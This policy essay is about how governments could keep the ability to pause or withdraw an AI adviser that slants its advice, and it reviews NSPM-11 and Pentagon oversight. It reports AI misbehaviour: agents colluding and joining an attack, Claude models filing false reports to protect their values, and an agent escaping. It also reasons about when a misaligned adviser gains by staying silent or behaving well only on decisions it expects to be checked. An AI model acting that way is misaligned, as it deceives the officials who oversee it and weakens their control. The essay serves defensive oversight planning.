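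If a minister responded to fears about misalignment by putting every AI system under one small, highly trusted office, she would make a rogue AI easier to stop but give that office a better chance of seizing power. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

### Whether competing advisers would expose one another

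Buying from several suppliers might also protect against slanted advice, if one adviser reported another's omissions. That would make the fourth condition, that nobody notices the slant, less likely to hold. If each of two advisers has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are misaligned is 4% if their flaws are independent, but still 20% if they learned from the same data and share the same flaws.

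Two misaligned advisers would not necessarily cooperate either. Suppose each knows the other is slanting its advice, and each gets half of the influence it wants if both stay silent. An adviser that exposed its rival could get all the influence it wants, but if the rival managed to retaliate, both would lose their positions. An adviser does better by exposing its rival if the chance of successful retaliation is below 50%. Above 50%, both do better by staying silent, even without an agreement.

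A misaligned adviser could also accuse an honest one. The minister might then face two capable systems blaming each other, much as the tsar faced quarrelling ministries. Unlike him, she can have the accusations checked quickly. Finding a missing fact in thousands of pages is hard, but checking it takes minutes once an adviser has pointed to the page. If she acts only on accusations that her staff can confirm in the original documents, she doesn't have to decide which adviser to trust.

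The evidence on whether AI systems would report each other is limited and mixed. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately shared information, and many joined an attack. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models often gave false reports that protected Claude's values, while models from other developers rarely did. That is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different supplier.

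Departments could test this by giving one supplier's model briefings that another supplier's model had deliberately slanted, and counting how often it reported the slant. Some of the briefings should favour an outcome that would benefit both models, such as a larger role for AI in government. If the reviewing model caught most slants but regularly missed the ones that benefited both models, a second adviser would be a poor defence in the cases where the minister most needed one.

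### Leaders who hand over decisions willingly

The claim about the adviser assumes that leaders would want to switch the system off but consider the consequences too severe. They might instead decide that AI should govern, and not want to take power back.

In November 2026 this became a public dispute. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

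Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Altman and Wang run competing AI businesses, so they had a commercial reason to take the popular side. The views of some employees are not company policy.

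Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination, but it is harder to apply to an adviser. Ranking spending bids, drafting a minister's options and summarising the objections to them are all tasks. A government could hand each of these to AI separately, without ever deciding that AI should govern, and still end up with ministers approving goals that the AI chose.

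There is a serious case for handing some decisions to AI. If an AI judged which patients needed urgent treatment more accurately than doctors did, more patients would die if doctors kept making the decision. Carlsmith thought that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right for humanity, but he wanted people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they were doing. A government that relied on an AI adviser would find that difficult, because much of what it knew about whether to trust AI would come from the adviser.

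This possibility mainly challenges the fifth condition. A government that never wants to switch its adviser off could keep it for decades even if removing it would be easy. The worry would look overstated if governments that gave AI the power to make binding decisions set an end date, reviewed the results without the AI's help, and sometimes let the power lapse. It would look more credible if a law made an AI's recommendation binding unless an official could justify overruling it, even if all the law's supporters in the legislature voted freely.

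## Keeping the ability to switch the adviser off

A government that may one day want to switch off its adviser has to prepare while it still trusts the system, because the people who could do the work may have left by the time it is needed. The six measures below run roughly in the order a government would take them. Naming who decides takes almost no effort, but the later measures need skilled staff and somebody with the power to order the work. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

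### Naming who decides, and on what evidence

A government can set out on a single page which official may order a switch-off, who the deputy is, and what evidence they need. Neither official should run the adviser or depend on its budget. The page should treat a short pause separately from a lasting withdrawal, because a pause is much less disruptive and so weaker suspicion is enough to justify it.

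In the earlier example, keeping a misaligned adviser would do 100 units of harm and withdrawing it would do 20, so withdrawal was justified only if the suspicion of misalignment was at least 20%. Suppose a week's pause does only 0.5 units of harm, and staff use the week to compare recent briefings with the original documents. If they would recognise a misaligned adviser half the time, the pause is worthwhile whenever the suspicion is above 1.25%. If they would also wrongly condemn 5% of sound advisers, that threshold rises to about 3.7%. The analyst's memo about six omissions should have raised the minister's suspicion to 17%, which is enough to justify a pause but not a withdrawal.

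Low thresholds mean more false alarms. They also make a pause easier to trigger on purpose, since a foreign intelligence service that knew what evidence was needed could plant it just before a crisis. The official therefore needs some freedom to delay a pause if they give written reasons.

This measure fails if the official never uses the power, or if the standard of evidence rises whenever a complaint comes close to meeting it. An easy check is to ask five senior people separately who could switch the adviser off tonight. If they give different names, the measure isn't working.

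### Keeping staff who can do the work

A government does not have to keep everybody the adviser replaced. If the adviser does the work of 40 analysts and only a quarter of that work is urgent, ten people could cover the urgent part. If each of them spent one day a week practising the work without the adviser, that would take as much time as two full-time jobs. The practice could be useful in itself, such as writing a briefing from the original documents and comparing it with the adviser's.

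If 15% of the ten left each year and nobody trained successors, only four or five would remain after five years. The measure can also fail even when every post is filled, if people use AI on their practice day. Warning signs are posts that stay vacant for months, falling scores on yearly cases done without AI, and a group in which everyone joined before the government adopted the adviser.

The Pentagon may not know how many employees it has lost who can work without AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, and Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the department had no plan to review the effects of its staff reductions. The department has also been slow to count the people who work on AI.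 In September 2025, GAO's recommendation that it set a timeline for fully defining and identifying them was still open. A list of people who can work without AI would probably be at least as hard to compile.

### Rehearsing without the adviser

In a rehearsal, the staff do the work together, to real deadlines, with the adviser switched off. A ministry's border desk, for example, might receive 600 reports a day. Normally the adviser condenses them, and the desk sends the minister a briefing with three options at 7 a.m.

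At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, the official with the power to pause the adviser orders it off for 72 hours. Twelve people take over, working from the original reports. A small exercise team has placed ten important but fictitious reports among the 1,800 that arrive over the three days. The minister knows which ones they are, so she doesn't act on them.

| What the ministry checks | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
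| Every copy of the adviser stops | Within an hour, including at contractors | Any copy is still running the next morning |
| The three morning briefings arrive | All by 8 a.m. | Any after 10 a.m. |
| Staff find the planted reports | Eight or more of the ten | Five or fewer |
| The options are usable | A panel finds a workable option every morning | No workable option on any one morning |
| Nobody turns to another AI system | No use at all | Any use that staff concealed |
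| The adviser stays off | For the full 72 hours | Somebody restores it early for convenience |

One fail is enough to fail the rehearsal. A result between pass and fail means repeating that part within three months.

Suppose the briefings arrive at 7:40, 8:30 and 9:45, each with a workable option, and the staff find seven of the ten planted reports. On Wednesday morning, somebody notices that a contractor's mapping program is still sending questions to the adviser. The analysts did fairly well, but the ministry has failed because of the mapping program. It now knows about a connection that was missing from its list.

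The briefings also got later each day, probably because people were tired. Twelve people may be enough for three days but not for a month, so a long switch-off would probably cost more per day than this one did. Ten planted reports are too few to give a precise score, so the ministry would need several rehearsals.

After the rehearsal, the ministry can run the adviser on the same 1,800 reports and compare its briefings with the staff's. If the adviser leaves out options that the staff included, and the omissions mostly favour one outcome, that is evidence of a slant. The reports have to reach the adviser in the usual way, or it may recognise the test.

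The rehearsal takes 36 days of staff time and perhaps another 40 for the exercise team, or about a third of one employee's year in total. The minister also gets worse briefings for three days. Ministries can easily make the test too gentle by choosing a quiet week, excusing important offices, or letting the adviser prepare summaries the day before. If every office passes on the first attempt, or the list of excused offices keeps growing, the rehearsal has probably become a formality.

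An American commander would have another reason to avoid such a test, because exercises without meaningful use of AI risk a funding review under Hegseth's January strategy.

### Using models of different origin

A ministry can switch off its AI adviser without losing AI support if it keeps a second supplier's model ready. The second model needs security approval, access to the ministry's data and some regular work, perhaps a fifth of the total. The ministry has to pay for a second contract and test every new version of both models, and hackers have another system to attack.

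Models from different suppliers may still share flaws. To test for this, the ministry can give both models the same 200 documents, each with one planted error. If each model misses 20% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about eight of the same errors. If both miss the same 30, they share weaknesses, and the second model is a poor check on the first. The second model would still be useful in an outage, as long as its approval hasn't lapsed and somebody has used it recently.

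### Commissioning second opinions from people

For some major decisions, a team that has not seen the adviser's work should write its own assessment from original documents and interviews. Auditors already work partly this way. In its AI strategy, GAO (2026) states that AI cannot replace "first-hand evidence and direct observation" from site visits and talking to the people involved.

Suppose a ministry makes 40 major decisions a year and commissions a second opinion on ten of them. If five people spent two weeks on each, the work would take a little over two full-time jobs. The ministry should pick the ten at random, after the adviser has delivered its advice, so that the adviser cannot predict which decisions will be checked and behave well only on those.

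If the adviser slants six of the 40 decisions, and the team notices a slant in half of the cases it reviews, the team has about a 56% chance of catching at least one in a year. If the adviser slants only one, the chance is 12.5%. Provided that discovery leads to removal, even 12.5% is slightly above the yearly exposure rate at which ten years of patient advising stopped being worthwhile for the adviser in the earlier example. The ministry can also add to the review every decision about the adviser's own role or replacement, where a slant seems most likely.

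The measure fails if the team takes two weeks to study a crisis that lasts two days, starts from the adviser's summary, or reports after the minister has decided. One warning sign is that the team's options nearly always match the adviser's, even in their wording. The options might also match because the adviser is good, so the team should record where it found each one.

### Giving dissenters a route to the top

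Warnings about the adviser should go directly to the official who can pause it, bypassing both the adviser and the office that runs it. A ministry could break this rule by accident if it uses AI to sort and summarise its correspondence. An analyst's two-page memo might then reach the minister as one line in a daily digest. A mailbox that no AI system reads would prevent this.

Checking 40 warnings a year, at five days each, would be about one full-time job, mostly spent on false alarms. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps people send warnings, but somebody still has to read them.

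The route for warnings fails if it leads to an office whose success depends on people using AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees the responsible use of AI, but its *Organization* page describes its mission as "accelerating" the adoption of AI and other data tools. Until August 2025, the office's chief reported to the deputy secretary of defense. That arrangement dated from 2021 and was meant to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The chief now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, so a warning sent through the office must pass through one more superior before it reaches the deputy secretary.

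A sudden drop in warnings from staff is another bad sign. If warnings fall from 40 a year to two while the adviser stays the same, staff have probably stopped sending them.

### Which measures would reveal a slant

Most of the six measures help more with ordinary failures, such as an outage, an obvious error or a supplier that withdraws its model.

| Measure | Ordinary failure | Hidden slant |
|---|---|---|
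| Named official | Stops a faulty system quickly | Can act on a suspicion but does not produce one |
| Skilled staff | Keep urgent work going | May notice a slant if they also check live briefings |
| Rehearsal | Shows what breaks | Can reveal one if the ministry compares the two sets of briefings |
| Models of different origin | Replace a broken model | May reveal a slant that the models don't share |
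| Human second opinions | Catch serious mistakes in the cases they cover | Can reveal missing options without relying on AI |
| Route for dissent | Reports faults | Passes on what somebody has noticed |

A government that took only the measures in the first and last rows could respond well to evidence that the adviser was slanting its advice, but would have no regular way to find that evidence. Of the six measures, human second opinions are the best for large, rare decisions, while matched-case testing is better for routine ones. None of the six would reliably catch an adviser that slanted only one decision in ten years.

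### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, governs AI in the American military and intelligence agencies. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Commanders and agency heads are accountable for lawful use, but the published text doesn't specify who may order a switch-off or how much evidence they need.

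In his section of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the standard as requiring a system that is "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would work well for a program that crashes. With slanted advice, monitoring the system is harder than disconnecting it, because a decision doesn't show which option the adviser left out.

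GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers lost data and degraded performance, including when malfunctions or attacks cause them. The published text never uses the term again. The definition might not cover a slanted adviser anyway, since its measured performance could stay excellent.

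The memorandum criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to make sure they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. This is close to the fourth measure and would make an adviser easier to replace. But the memorandum does not require that the models have different origins or that two of them work on the same question.

Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models available "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing rules and submit standard testing methods for review. New models could therefore arrive before agencies had agreed how to test them. Nguyen thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The text supports that reading, but agencies have to work on both with the same staff in the same weeks.

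The published text doesn't mention human second opinions, a route for dissent or rehearsing without AI. It creates a reserve of outside AI experts, but no reserve of people who can do the work without AI.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a list of prohibited uses and minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC found no such framework in the new memorandum. However, NSPM-11 ordered a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, which may fill some of the gaps. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

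### The clause against vendor off switches

One clause of NSPM-11 requires that no company or adversary be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the approval condition applies only to modifications. If it does, a supplier is not allowed to have any means of disabling the system, even one it would use only with permission. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets the clause as barring a company from pulling a model from military use on its own.

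The clause has a good purpose. A supplier with a remote off switch could use it to win a contract dispute during a war, and a hacker who broke into the supplier could use the switch too. The ban on unapproved changes also makes it unlawful for a supplier to alter the adviser's leanings in a quiet update.

But the supplier may be the first to learn that a model is faulty. Suppose a flaw affects one briefing in 200. A ministry that reads 200 briefings a month would see it about once a month and might blame carelessness. Across 500 such customers, there would be about 500 cases a month, and if only 2% led to a complaint, the supplier would receive ten. It could then stop the model everywhere that night if the clause didn't keep the military's copy running until an official agreed to stop it.

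A government can keep control of the off switch and still benefit from what the supplier knows about the adviser. A contract could require the supplier to report serious faults within an hour to the official who can pause the adviser. The delay from going through that official matters little if the official responds promptly. This arrangement would fail if the official assumed that the supplier was seeking leverage, or had no staff able to judge the report.

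Nothing in the clause forbids such warnings, but a supplier might hesitate to give them too often because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for mission-critical uses, and they must report each one to the White House in writing. Legislators could ask to see those reports, which would amount to a list of systems that agencies find hard to give up.

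### Rules for weapons that do not cover advice

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

The existing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It does not cover an AI that drafts a commander's options, even if those options lead to a strike. In a letter about the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. If the Pentagon extended the directive to targeting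 recommendations, it would cover AI advice in at least one field.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This settles who answers for a bad decision, but it doesn't give that person a way to notice that the advice was slanted.

A Senate committee has proposed more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require a way to intervene in or terminate the systems it covers, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how those systems selected targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses. Its manual controls come closest to the second and third measures, but they apply only to the use of force.

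The bill would give the testing to the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, which has shrunk sharply. Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO found that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Even if all 30 civilians only assessed programmes, each would have nearly six.

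### Three people for 378 uses of AI

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. At the time the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO audit published on 14 October. That is 126 uses for each person in the office, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. These three people are not the only safeguard, because the department leaves most of the work to the armed services and agencies. Nine of the ten parts of the department that GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or started to.

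Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes more of the audit. The office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions" while it reorganised. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, which would handle much of the most sensitive advice. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models.

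Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that officials said projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. GAO surveyed only ten projects, which cannot represent all 378. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The number of filled posts a year from now would be a simple test of whether the Pentagon is serious about the staff shortage.

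### Outside auditors and a 35-second halt

The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September applies to the suppliers of AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before those standards are set.

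Audits could help a ministry that can't inspect a supplier itself, particularly if auditors check whether the supplier's tests catch models with planted aims. But the suppliers will choose the auditors, and an audit of a supplier's controls doesn't show what its model leaves out of a minister's briefing.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop the model output of a job (a task running on OpenAI's computers) within 35 seconds of a halt order. This speed is useful when agents are breaking into other systems. But after OpenAI's agent escaped in September, an alert took up to 18 minutes to reach human reviewers, about 30 times as long as the halt would take. Slanted advice could go unnoticed for years, so a faster halt would make almost no difference.

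A government could still ask for a central switch that halts the computers running its adviser, and time the halt during a rehearsal. The switch would at least make the first row of the rehearsal table easier to pass. On the stricter reading of NSPM-11, OpenAI could not hold such a switch for a system the military depends on, so the government would have to hold it.
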